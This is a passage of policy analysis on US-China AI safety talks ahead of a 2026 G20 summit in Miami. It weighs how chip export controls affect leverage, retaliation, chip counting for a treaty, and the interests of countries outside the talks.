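Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The summit's main subjects are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump expects Xi to attend. By July the United States had cut back the summit's agenda, and unnamed sources described the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The trade truce ends less than four weeks after the summit, so AI safety will compete with tariffs and minerals for the leaders' time. George Chen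 of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

### Do export controls make an agreement easier?

People who want an international agreement disagree about whether chip controls make one more likely. Supporters say the controls allow more time for safety work, give Washington something to bargain with, and make the world's compute easier to count. Opponents think the controls increase hostility, push China to build its own chip supply, and leave both governments with less reason to agree.

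Amodei has argued that withholding chips from China gives democratic countries room to develop AI more carefully. China has less compute than it wants, although the effect of export controls on its models is hard to separate from other causes. Any time gained helps safety only if developers use it to be more careful. Bessent gave a different reason for keeping the lead, telling CNBC that American laboratories needed it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the aim is always to stay ahead, developers will never have a good time to slow down. Amodei's pacing plan is meant to use some of the lead for safety, but it is voluntary.

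Time is also limited because China is building its own chip industry. Lee wrote in May that Beijing had delayed H200 purchases while officials debated whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on the United States. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, though DeepSeek's founder is more optimistic. The controls didn't start China's effort to make its own chips, but they gave Chinese companies fewer alternatives.

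There is good evidence that the controls give Washington leverage. Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls in May, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). In November Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping further controls was very important for China. But the United States has used this leverage mostly for trade. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and in November 2025 Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. There is no public evidence that Washington has offered China chips in exchange for a safety commitment.

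China can retaliate too. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned in DigiChina of a cycle in which each control leads to another. He would rather the two countries cooperated on defending critical infrastructure. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected after the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has broken off safety talks over other disputes before, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

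Even so, the controls haven't stopped the AI talks. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons came two years after the first chip controls, and the Shenzhen meeting took place days after the latest ones. The talks might have gone further without the controls, so this evidence rules out only the strongest form of the hostility argument. Talks may become harder in the next few months. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats in the new Congress want stricter controls.

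Export controls have a mixed effect on efforts to count chips. Licences and customer checks create records that a treaty inspectorate could use. New chips are also fairly easy to register, because most advanced ones come from TSMC's factories. But the controls give smugglers a reason to hide chips, and they encourage production in China, where American officials can't inspect the factories. An agreement could require China to open them, but the United States would have to offer something in return, perhaps access to the chips it now withholds.

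The argument about incentives may matter most for a treaty, because a government that is behind has reason to suspect that a cap would make its position permanent. China gives a similar reason for refusing to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms cuts, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. By keeping China behind in compute, the controls could make it less willing to accept limits on training. Yet being behind also gave Beijing a reason to talk, since it feared what Mythos could do to Chinese networks. Both effects are possible if a weaker country wants warnings and crisis channels but not limits. In September, the two governments agreed to roughly that kind of arrangement, with warnings and a crisis channel.

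### Countries outside the talks

Most governments have had little say in these proposals and talks. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Many of these countries want access to AI as much as protection from its risks. At the New Delhi summit India emphasised sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. In 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Developing countries could see an agreement that only limited training as a way to keep them dependent on the few countries that already had frontier models.

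European governments lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, so they have reason to want guarantees about supply as well as safety. The EU already has a binding law that could serve as a starting point for common standards. South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, has not been invited to the G20 summit in Miami because of its dispute with Washington, so it can't raise its concerns there.

Some smaller countries have more influence than their place in the talks suggests. A treaty that counted chips would need the Netherlands to account for lithography machines, South Korea for memory, and Taiwan for most of the chips. Taiwan already stops TSMC from moving its most advanced manufacturing processes abroad. But Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Taiwan's future increasingly depends on talks between Washington and Beijing in which it has no seat. She added that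 bargaining harder for a seat could anger the United States, which Taiwan relies on for protection.
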